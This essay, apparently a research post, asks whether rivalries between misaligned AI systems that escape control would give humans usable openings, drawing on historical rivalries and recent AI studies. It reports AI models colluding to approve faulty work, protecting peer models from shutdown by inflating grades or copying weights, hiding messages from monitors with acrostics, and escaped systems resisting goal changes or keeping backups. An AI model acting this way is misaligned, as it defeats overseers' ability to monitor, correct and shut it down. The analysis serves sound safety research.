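The London data suggest that slow participants miss opportunities and also risk having faster firms accept offers that were fair when posted but have since become bad. The six fastest firms won about 82 percent of the races. Everybody else did about 20 percent of the trading against outdated prices, but supplied about 58 percent of those prices. Humans who left an offer open to two AI systems would run the same risk, because one of the systems might accept it after noticing a change in the situation that the humans hadn't yet noticed.

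Exchanges could remove much of this advantage by changing their rules. Budish and colleagues propose processing orders in batches, for example once a second, so that being a millisecond faster would be worth only a thousandth as much. This works because traders must go through the exchange. Humans might impose a similar delay on AI systems whose communications they still control, but misaligned systems that had escaped control would have no reason to accept it.

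Both stand-ins have weaknesses that better data wouldn't fix. Most splits never become wars. The Soviet–Chinese split lasted up to 33 years, depending on how it is dated, but it isn't counted in the figures on great-power war because Levy's list omits the fighting of 1969. A war can also widen an opening by making each side need allies more, so the fighting and the opening may end years apart.

Two AI systems might hide a split from a government, make peace, or fake a split to set a trap. A price gap can't do any of these things because it has no intentions. Traders also had an average of about 900 chances a day in the pair of securities that Budish and colleagues studied, and nearly every gap closed as they expected. If they lost money on one, they could adjust their software and try again within minutes. A government facing its first split between powerful AI systems would have no earlier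 attempts to learn from and might not get a second chance.

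## What changes when a rival can be copied, saved and restored?

Copying prevents some of the events that have ended splits between states, most importantly the death of a leader. It also lets rivals negotiate and grow in ways that no state could. A split between AI systems might therefore last far longer than any historical one, or end almost immediately.

In 1762 Empress Elizabeth of Russia died while her country was at war with Prussia. Her nephew and successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and made peace with him in May. By July Russian troops, who had until recently been Austria's allies, stood beside the Prussians at a battle against Austria.

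Stalin's 1948 break with the Yugoslav leader Tito also eased only after Stalin died. In June 1955 Khrushchev signed a declaration in Belgrade that reconciled the two countries for a time. But the change of leader also contributed to two new splits. Khrushchev's approach to Yugoslavia and his denunciation of Stalin helped to drive Albania away from Moscow, and the denunciation damaged relations with China too.

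A copyable agent is one that can be duplicated, saved and restored with its goals and memory intact. It needs no successor, so its policy would not be reversed by one, as Russia's was when Peter III took the throne in 1762 and made peace with Prussia.

### What ends rivalries between states

Famous deaths, like famous splits, are a poor sample. Bennett's *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (1996) instead analyses rivalries from 1816 to 1988, and counts one as over only after a settlement. In Bennett's model, the two sides settle when their leaders will accept the same terms at the same time. Rivalries were more likely to end when the rivals faced military threats from others and when the issues between them mattered less. Neither the balance of power between the rivals nor a war between them made a difference.

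Domestic politics also matters. Bennett's *Democracy, regime change, and rivalry termination* (1996) found strong support for a link between regime change and the end of rivalries, and somewhat weaker support for a link with democracy. Bennett's *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) tested the competing explanations for rivalry duration together, using 63 long-running rivalries. Domestic politics and the importance of the issues were the most likely causes. The results for security depended on how Bennett measured it, so the effect of outside threats is less certain than the 1996 study suggests.

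The 1998 study also found that rivalries became more likely to end as they got older. Bennett used a Weibull model, in which the rate at which rivalries of age t end is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines whether the risk rises or falls with age. If k is 1, age makes no difference. Bennett's result implies that k is above 1, which means the risk rises with age. With k = 2, for example, a rivalry that has lasted 40 years is twice as likely to end in the near future as one that has lasted 20.

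Scholars still disagree about which domestic changes help end a rivalry. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) finds that a rivalry is much more likely to end when the groups that keep a leader in office change, and that a change of regime has a separate effect. In *A certain gamble*, Saunders (2023) studied rivalries that ended between 1919 and 2010 and found no effect from such a shift in support or from leaders losing office irregularly. Only reform of the governing institutions made an ending more likely, whether the state became more democratic or less. Saunders argues that a new leader's friendly policies may be insincere or short-lived, whereas institutional reform is hard to undo, so it gives the other side a better reason to risk cooperating.

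In research on wars, the loss of a leader matters more. *Killing Kony* (Tiernay, 2015) found that civil wars were about five times as likely to end when a rebel leader was captured or killed. *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change* (Quiroz Flores, 2012) found that in wars between states, changes of leader were more likely to bring peace in autocracies than in democracies, and that the effect faded as a war went on. Both studies cover only rivals that were already fighting.

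### Which of these causes would still work

How much immortality would prolong rivalries depends on the disputed question of how much leaders' departures contribute to ending them. Suppose rivalries end at a combined rate of 0.1 a year, so that they last 10 years on average, and leaders' departures account for 0.04 of that 0.1. If leaders never depart and nothing else changes, the average rises to about 17 years. If departures account for only 0.005, as someone persuaded by Saunders might expect, the average rises to about 10.5 years.

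Research by the political scientist Schub, summarised by PRI (2021), suggests that states are more willing to tolerate a burdensome peace when they expect the other side's leaders to change. Where peace is a heavy burden, two changes of leader in the past ten years are associated with a chance of war about 2 percentage points lower in a given year than no changes. Where the burden is light, turnover has no measurable effect. PoliSciData adds that states heavily burdened by peace are more likely to attack if they see little prospect of turnover. An AI system facing a rival that never dies could not wait for a better successor, so it might fight sooner.

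But turnover can also be dangerous. *Same as the Old Boss?* argues that new leaders have reason to bluff about their resolve, which can lead both sides to take steps that make war more likely. A rival that never changed would have to establish its reputation only once. The evidence from states doesn't show which of these effects would be stronger between AI systems.

The closest counterpart to a change of regime is a change in an AI system's goals, through retraining or replacement by a different model. Developers can do this to systems they control. A misaligned system that had escaped would have reason to resist, because it is less likely to achieve its present goals if somebody changes them. Even a voluntary change might not reassure a rival, since the system could save a version with the old goals and restore it later. If Saunders is right that reform works because it is hard to undo,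 a change of goals loses much of its value when the system can restore an earlier version.

Copying might also make it easier for rivals to reassure each other. One system could give its rival a copy of itself to test in thousands of simulated situations, which no government can do with its leader. The rival would still need to verify that the copy matched the system in charge and that no other version was stored or running elsewhere.

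Threats from outsiders, including humans, would still matter. If Bennett's 1996 finding carries over, a campaign to shut down both rivals would make them more willing to settle with each other. People who wanted to keep the rivals divided would do better to threaten at most one of them. The threat would also have to be large, because a system with backups on three continents would lose little if a single data centre were shut down.

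The importance of the issue is the only cause that copying leaves more or less unchanged. Two systems that care little about the issue should still settle sooner than two that care about nothing else.

### Could an alliance or a hostility become permanent?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the best-known argument that digital agents could preserve their goals almost indefinitely. It argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Computers can keep many copies of the same data and use the good copies to repair a damaged one. Agents may also change as they learn, which is a harder problem to solve.

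Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* restates the argument and describes a safeguard, which is to reload the original AI periodically and have it check whether later systems still hold to its goals. It compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution and treating their answers as decisive. It also points out that death has always limited how long any set of values or rulers could last, and that digital beings wouldn't face this limit.

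This argument is about what somebody could build, and two misaligned rivals might be unable or unwilling to build it. Stable goals also don't guarantee a stable relationship, because a change in circumstances could turn two allied systems into enemies even if neither changed its goals.

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 bilateral alliances between states, signed between 1816 and 1989. Thirty-four percent ended because a member broke the agreement, 25 percent because the members replaced it with a new one, 16 percent because it had served its purpose, and 11 percent because an outside power conquered a member. Alliances were more likely to end early after a change in a member's power, its internal politics or the threats it faced, or after a member found a new ally. Copyable agents could avoid most changes in internal politics, but not changes in their power,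 the threats they face or the allies available to them.

If two AI systems formed an alliance because people might shut them down, they would lose that reason to cooperate once they had defeated those people. They might then fall out, but too late for any human to take advantage.

Alliances between states also seem to become more likely to dissolve the longer they last. Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) found this pattern in 207 alliances. An alliance of agents that didn't age might instead have a constant or even falling risk of dissolving. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, half of such alliances would survive for 69 years, and at 0.01 percent, half would survive for about 6,900. Data spanning 168 years cannot show whether such a low risk is possible.

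The same arithmetic applies to hostility. Permanent hostility would give a third party a very long opening, while a permanent alliance would give it none, so the relationship the rivals first settled into would matter much more than it does between states. The average length of a rivalry would also be nearly useless for forecasting. If half of all AI rivalries ended in a deal within a week and the rest lasted for centuries, a forecast of some decades would be wrong in every case.

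### How copying could end a split sooner

Khrushchev and Tito's delegations talked for a week before they signed the Belgrade declaration. Two AI systems could assign a pair of copies to each disputed issue and hold all the talks at once, which would save time even if the copies thought no faster than the originals. If there were 30 issues and each took two days, negotiating them in turn would take 60 days, while parallel talks would take two. The saving would be smaller if some issues had to be settled before others. If the longest chain of such issues had five in it, the talks would take ten days, however many copies took part.

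A side could also end the split by outgrowing its rival. Suppose two AI systems start with equal numbers of copies, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. After ten months the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold, so the first outnumbers the second 32 to 1. States also grow at different rates, but no country could multiply its forces a thousandfold within a year. Bennett's finding that the balance of power has no effect on how long rivalries last is therefore weak evidence about rivalries between systems that can.

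Copies need chips and electricity to run, which limits how much a rival can grow by copying itself. Humans who control data centres therefore have something valuable to offer the side that is growing more slowly. But by offering it, they might give that side the advantage and end the split themselves.

### Do copies stay alike?

Copies start out identical but may not remain so. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too. Two copies of one model might similarly come to pursue different goals if they took over different half-finished work.

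Some divergence from instructions may be predictable. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to violate an instruction that opposed a strongly held value, such as security or privacy, than one that supported it. If all copies of a model share the same strong values, pressure might push them in the same direction, so they could drift far from their instructions while still behaving alike.

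A side that worried about divisions among its own copies could regularly restore them to a saved version, but they would lose whatever they had learned since, including about the rival. It could instead let them keep learning and risk a split. A split would give humans an opportunity that didn't exist when the rivalry began.

### How many rivals are there?

A list of historical splits takes the state as its unit, but copyable agents have no obvious unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses the philosopher David Chalmers's classification of what the individual behind a conversation might be. The candidates include the model, the hardware running it, a single virtual instance, and a "thread" of instances that take over the conversation from each other. The paper is about where a mind might be located, but anyone counting rivals has to choose among the same candidates.

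The number of possible rivalries depends on whether we count models or copies. Two models with 100 running copies each form one pair if we count models, but 19,900 pairs if we count copies, and 9,900 of those pairs are two copies of the same model. A forecaster who multiplied the historical chance of a split by 19,900 would expect a great many splits, but copies that share goals and memories wouldn't fall out independently of each other. Treating each model as a single actor could be just as wrong if the copies had diverged.

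*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes counting AIs by their goals. It imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. By the same reasoning, a third party's offer can divide twins who don't care about each other, but not twins who are happy as long as either succeeds.

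Under Arbel and colleagues' rule, even exact copies can be rivals. Some goals are satisfied only if the agent achieves them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend does it. If two copies each wanted to be the one that controlled a particular data centre, they would be rivals from the moment of copying, without any difference in training or experience.

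Whether a model treats a copy as itself seems to depend partly on training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five openly available models on short factual statements about what "I" refers to, but not about what the model should want or do. They then told each model that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether it was the same self. Without the training, fewer than 1 percent of answers were yes. The share was 70 percent after training that "I" refers to the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), 80 percent for its goal and 83 percent for its preferences. No answers were yes after training that "I" refers to the single running process.

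Training also affected which shutdown proposals the models would accept. Before training, they approved 47 percent of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical deployment. After training, models that identified with their goal approved 95 percent. Models that identified with their weights approved 74 percent if the replacement was identical, but only 18 percent if it was unrelated. These were answers to imagined scenarios, and a system with real power might behave differently. Still, they suggest that a developer could influence, perhaps without meaning to, whether copies see each other as rivals or as one side.

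### Does collusion outlast its causes?

Collusion is cooperation between AI systems against the rules or interests of the people they work for. If it stopped whenever the reward for it did, humans could break up a partnership between AI systems by removing the reward. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether it does, using three models from different companies. Pairs of agents repeatedly checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, while a reward favoured approving the work anyway. The paper counted an episode as collusion when both agents approved.

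The method requires saving and restoring the participants. Cahyono saved 45 pairs once their collusion had formed, then resumed the same histories under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later episodes in which the original pairs colluded.

| Condition after the save | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
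| Reward stops, and a notice tells the agents so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, but each improper approval costs points and brings an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Once it had started, the agents' memory of earlier episodes was enough to keep it going, and it usually continued even when Cahyono deleted part of that memory.

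Replacing one partner ended the collusion only if the reward had also stopped. Even then, the remaining agent still approved improperly in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model, while a fresh copy of the same model in the other seat never did. The two copies behaved differently because they remembered different things. When the reward continued and the newcomer was a different model, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. The experienced partner therefore made collusion more likely, but the reward alone accounted for many of the cases.

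Cooperation between AI systems can survive the loss of the incentive that created it, and introducing a new partner from another developer doesn't reliably prevent this. If a government tried to break up an alliance between AI systems by removing the incentive, the alliance might still last a long time.

The experiment provides much less evidence about loyalty. The agents had no conflicting goals and no third party offered either of them a better deal, so nothing tempted them to betray each other. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partner, even though telling the truth lost the partner points. Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever sent it. Once Cahyono made the rule possible to follow, they rejected all but 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work, so the collusion looks more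 like a bad habit than loyalty.

The persistence may also be specific to the task. On a second kind of task, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25, although this version used only five saved histories. The main runs lasted at most five episodes after the change, too few to show how long collusion would last. Cahyono also kept only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and acknowledges that slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

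Humans might be able to use the same method on a real split. If they held a saved copy of one of the rivals, they could try an offer on it, then restore it and try a different one before approaching the original. No government has been able to rehearse with its actual adversary. But the copy might recognise the rehearsal and give misleading answers. It also would not know what the original had learned since the save, including any deal the original had made with its rival.

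## Would AI systems that were trained alike split as states do?

Probably less often, and for less time. The main exception is when two systems want the same thing and each wants it for itself.

A list of historical splits can't show whether AI systems that were trained alike would split, because it includes only cases where a split happened. Suppose past splits stayed exploitable for two years on average. If only one in four pairs of AI rivals ever developed a split that humans could exploit, the average over all pairs would be six months, even before any correction for speed. So a forecaster also needs to know how likely such a split is, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

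### Would they combine against humans?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI systems would not collude by default. Collusion is easier when there are few participants with similar histories and goals, when they can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, and when a plot can succeed even if some refuse to join. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, restricting communication to narrow channels, and making sure that a single defector can expose a plot. They can also deny the systems a shared clock, which makes joint action harder to time. Drexler notes that some of this is good engineering anyway, since people who want reliable answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise the results.

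Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. But his argument assumes that people still control the arrangement, and that premise is weak when the argument is applied to rivals that humans hope to divide. Drexler has in mind systems that answer questions and see only what people show them. Systems that had escaped their developers could talk freely and remember earlier dealings, and there might be only two of them, so most of the conditions would favour collusion.

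Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, replies that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to trap them into betraying each other. Each system could model the range of others it might be dealing with, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Humans couldn't take part because they can't model the systems well enough. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what people could do with them before stronger ones arrived months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could help design and build defences in advance.

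Two such systems can have reason to cooperate even if each ultimately wants to control everything. Some critics disagree because they think one system's gain is the other's loss, but competing for control doesn't make the contest zero-sum. Suppose humans will shut both systems down unless they combine, and that after defeating the humans they would toss a coin for control. Let each system value its own victory at 1 and the shutdown of both at 0. If the contest were zero-sum, each would value its rival's victory at −1, so the coin toss would be worth ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0, the same as shutdown. But a system that merely has a different goal doesn't mind the rival's success in itself, so it values that outcome at 0. The toss is then worth ½(1) + ½(0) = ½, and the system prefers to cooperate.

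However, a gain from cooperating doesn't determine who cooperates with whom, and this is the weakest point in Yudkowsky's argument. One of the systems might do even better by joining the humans. Let p be the chance that the two AI systems together defeat humans, and s the share of the winnings that this system would get. Let q be the chance that it and the humans together defeat the other AI, and h the share that humans offer. Siding with humans pays if

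q × h > p × s.

If p is 0.9 and s is one-half, the alliance with the other AI is worth 0.45. To beat that, humans would have to offer more than three-quarters of the winnings if q is 0.6, and no offer would be large enough if q is 0.4. The system would also have to believe the offer, which is difficult if it expects people to shut it down afterwards.

The online essay on mutually misaligned AGIs reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion from more ordinary assumptions. It presents two exotic routes to an alliance as plausible. The systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others without any contact, or they might inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. But according to the essay, neither is necessary, because the powerful only need to communicate with each other faster than with the weak, like the two industrial nations in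 its story of the tribe.

This argument depends heavily on better communication leading to agreement, but neighbouring states with excellent communications have often fought each other. AI systems also might not be able to communicate with each other better than people can communicate with them. As long as each system runs on its developer's computers, people can question it as much as they like and can try to block its messages to rival systems. The essay's argument is much stronger if the systems have escaped or can hide messages in ordinary text.

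### Rivals who shared out the colonies

European colonial expansion is the main historical case against relying on rivalry. The European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided up most of Africa and much of Asia with little fighting over who got what. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African delegate took part.

China's experience is closer to the plan of siding with one rival against another. In 1896 it signed a secret alliance with Russia against Japan, which had just defeated it in a war. Within two years Russia had taken Port Arthur, a Chinese naval base. In 1900 Russia and Japan were among eight powers that sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. Four years later they were at war with each other, largely on Chinese soil. Russia and Japan were indeed rivals, but China gained little from their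 rivalry.

Rivalry did help some weaker states. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and stayed independent, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a common border. It still had to give up large territories to both. The Ottoman Empire survived decades longer for a similar reason.

People chose these cases to make a point, so the cases aren't evidence of how often rivalry helps. They do show that two powers can have a real conflict of interest for years without giving a third party anything it can safely use. Colonial powers could also settle many disputes by giving each other somebody else's land. Two AI systems might do the same with computers and factories that people now own.

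### Would some systems take the human side?

Other critics of the essay expect some AI systems to be partly aligned, meaning that they care about people to some extent. Such systems would have a natural basis for an alliance with humans, whereas the misaligned ones would combine only out of necessity. The critics compare this with the Second World War, in which the democracies had more in common than Germany and Japan did. (A reader objects that the Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany.)

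One of these critics also expects the systems' flaws to differ, which would make an alliance better aligned than its members. For example, if two systems both want to preserve people, but one wants to abolish pleasure and the other wants to increase people's pleasure, they can agree to preserve people and leave pleasure alone.

The argument's weak premise is that the AI systems' flaws are independent. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. With twenty systems, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent if they succeed or fail independently, but 10 percent if they all succeed or fail together because developers trained them in the same way.

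Competition tends to make designs alike. On both sides, almost all fighter planes were biplanes in the First World War and monoplanes in the Second. The Manhattan Project did build two quite different kinds of atomic bomb, but it did so because nobody was sure which would work better.

Similar designs needn't produce similar goals. Some people expect that when training fails to instil the intended goal, each system will end up with a roughly random one. Others expect systems to fail in similar ways, because similar training favours the same simple substitutes for the intended goal. If the second group is right, there may be either few or very many partly aligned systems for humans to recruit.

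### Four kinds of similarity

Shared training could give two systems similar abilities, similar errors, similar goals or loyalty to each other, but none of these implies the next. Two chess programs can be equally strong and blunder in different positions. Two that blunder in the same positions can be used by opposing players. Two that both aim to win the same game are opponents, however alike they are.

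| What two systems have in common | How it could affect an opening |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Neither can easily defeat the other, but they may be able to negotiate quickly or in secret |
| Errors | One can't warn humans about a mistake that it makes too |
| Goals | They become allies if either one's success satisfies both, and rivals if each must succeed itself |
| Loyalty | Each refuses to betray the other even for a better offer |

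Research on language models provides good evidence about shared errors and some about coordination, but very little about goals or loyalty.

### Shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the average pair matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

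Some of this agreement has nothing to do with shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also choose some of the same ones. But in the larger set of models, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same basic architecture added about 8.

Accuracy mattered too. In the 71-model dataset, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. A shared developer adds only 2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models become more similar as they become more capable, and that this happens in more than one subject. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal, because buying systems from different companies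 may provide less diversity than it appears to, and the problem may grow as the systems improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to count twenty AI systems as twenty independent chances that one will break with the others.

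Shared errors can also look like collusion. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. A government that saw one AI system repeatedly approve another's faulty work might conclude that they were allies, when they were only prone to the same errors and neither was trying to help the other.

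### Coordination without communication

Two people who win a prize if they separately pick the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether more than twenty models can coordinate in this way, using questions that other researchers had already put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main measure is the coordination index,

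CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who choose option j. It gives the probability that two randomly chosen players match. If seven of ten players choose one option and the other three each choose a different one, the index is 42/90, or 0.47.

When asked to coordinate, a mixed group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Groups of models from a single family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. A prompt to choose the most culturally relevant answer brought mixed groups to the human level or above, so different training does little to prevent coordination when models are given such a prompt.

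Aharon and colleagues also varied how much two of OpenAI's open models reasoned before answering. More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often produced elaborate arguments and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoners will automatically converge, though these models are far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

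Researchers disagree about where such coordination comes from. *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (Barrie and Tornberg, 2025) argues that models which seem to develop a common convention in a naming game are only reproducing conventions from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the team that ran the original experiment, maintains that researchers can still study group behaviour that really does emerge and that differs between models. Either explanation would be bad for a third party. If Barrie and Tornberg are right, two rivals could coordinate simply because they were trained on the same data.

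Secret messages threaten an opening more directly. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, gave one copy of a model two words and told it which was the target. It wrote a description of each word, and a second copy with no access to the first had to identify the target from the descriptions. The pair scored only if it succeeded twice, once with each word as the target, so guessing would work 25 percent of the time. When the sender could write anything, five of the seven models succeeded on more than 90 percent of 300 word pairs, often by stating the answer.

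Shirnin and Kudelya then told the sender to hide its signal, and counted a trial as a failure if another AI model spotted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92 percent of the pairs. One trick was to make the first letters of a description's sentences spell "TARGET". The other six models succeeded on between 5 and 64 percent. Models with different architectures coordinated less well than models with the same one, so two systems from the same family could probably negotiate unnoticed in front of human monitors more easily than two from different families.

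These experiments measure how well the players can cooperate, not whether they would choose to. The players had no conflicting interests, and in the main game they were supposed to cooperate. In another version, the sender was told to mislead the receiver, and capable models often steered it to the wrong word. The same skill could therefore help one rival deceive the other.

### Traits passed on through training data

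Models might also come to share preferences because one learns from another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an odd form of this, called subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

If goals spread like this, rivals could become more alike without anyone intending it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences, varying the size of the added set, then asked 50 questions about the model's favourite animal, 100 times each.

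In one test the teacher loved wolves, and both the training and the questions began with the model's default instructions. The share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 9 to 50 percent at the best size but did not rise noticeably at the smallest sizes. When both began instead with instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 98 percent. When the training began with the default instructions but the questions had none, the share never rose above about 13 percent. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the student's weights instead of using LoRA.

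So this is weak evidence that rivals would acquire each other's goals by accident. A preference for wolves is also very different from a goal that a system would pursue against opposition. Developers could still pass on traits in more ordinary ways, for example by training a new model on text that openly shows an older model's preferences.

### Do models protect each other?

The nearest thing to evidence of loyalty comes from tests in which one model can save another from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model learned about its past dealings with another AI agent and was then given a task, such as grading that agent's work or clearing the server that held its weights. Doing the task properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent,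 for example by inflating its grade or copying its weights to another server. The rate reached 99 percent in some conditions. The models protected uncooperative agents too, though less than cooperative ones.

Critics of such tests worry that the prompts' wording encourages the behaviour. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent and the models learned of the relationship from documents. Her reply is fair, but a file that rates the other agent's trustworthiness out of ten is still quite a strong hint.

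*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction for most scenarios. When the replicators replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to harm a colleague, which might benefit humans too, rather than especially loyal to other AIs.

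The original rates also can't show how a model would treat a competitor's system. By default, the two agents shared a family name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2, according to the supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up study. Nobody offered the models anything for betraying the other agent. To prevent a split, loyalty would have to survive a better offer, and Cahyono's experiment on collusion didn't include one either.

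### Longer or shorter openings?

On the whole, shared training probably shortens the openings that splits between AI systems give humans. Systems that find the same solutions obvious should settle their disputes faster, and shared flaws make humans less likely to find a partly aligned ally among them. If the systems exchange secret messages, humans take longer to notice a split and have less time to use the opening, even if it lasts just as long.

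But similar goals can also create a split. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V were both Catholic monarchs, and they fought repeatedly over Milan because both wanted it. Their rivalry gave the Ottomans an opening, and in 1543 French and Ottoman fleets besieged Nice together. Lüthi makes a related point about the Soviet Union and China, whose shared ideology gave them more to quarrel about. Two AI systems with identical training might each try to acquire as much computing power as possible for itself, and would then compete for the same chips.

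Two AI systems that want the same chips could divide them instead of fighting. Suppose a group of data centres is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and a fight would destroy a fifth of that value. If each system thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 40 to each, so both would prefer an equal division. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, fighting is worth 56 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

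Shared training could make a split more or less likely. Systems with the same abilities and the same way of estimating odds should find it easier to agree on who would win. But if training had taught both to overrate themselves, that shared error would keep them from agreeing.

Some things can't be divided. For example, only one system can have the final say over how the next generation is trained. If two systems both insisted on having it and neither trusted the other to share it, the split could last until one won, and humans who still controlled the training computers would have something both sides wanted. A third party looking for a lasting split it could use between similar systems should therefore look less at differences in their training than at what each wants exclusively for itself.

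## What can history still contribute to an estimate?

Historical splits are still useful evidence of what closes an opening and how slowly governments notice one. They are a poor basis for estimating how long an opening will last, because the same split can give an estimate of four years or a day and a half, depending on how much of the process speeds up.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

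People who forecast from past cases often say they are taking the outside view, a phrase that carries authority because reference class forecasting has done well in studies. Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the phrase now gives the same authority to much looser reasoning. He lists things he has heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound weird, and guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He doesn't object to reference classes or to most of the other methods, but he wants people to drop the label and name the method, so that others can ask which cases it relies on and why.

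Kokotajlo thinks past cases help most when there are many of them, so he rejects the remark that only the outside view can help us understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. Yudkowsky proposes a stricter test, under which a forecaster is drawing an analogy rather than using a reference class if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Rivalry between AI systems seems to fail this test. Russia's break with Austria in 1762 and the Sino-Soviet split were two centuries apart, but both involved governments with mortal leaders and slow armies, and unlike AI systems, none of the participants could be copied.

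Defenders of the outside view reply that any question in a forecasting tournament also fits many reference classes. Forecasters have to choose among them by judgement, yet statistical reasoning still improves their forecasts. Relying on a detailed causal story instead may be worse, since people who predict politics that way often do badly. But the defenders concede that the evidence gets weaker as questions become less like those in tournaments. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objects that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", which is no reason to give them up. Kokotajlo stands by his advice, but agrees that much depends on whether it helps in actual conversations.

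I expect both sides to accept a forecast from old splits that lists its cases and admits how loose the comparison is. The forecaster's freedom in choosing the cases is a more serious problem. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning the 2016 election. The article put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", none of whom had ever won. The definition of the class assumed the answer. Someone who collects "serious" splits, but counts a split as serious only if it lasted, makes the same mistake.

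### What the tournaments cover

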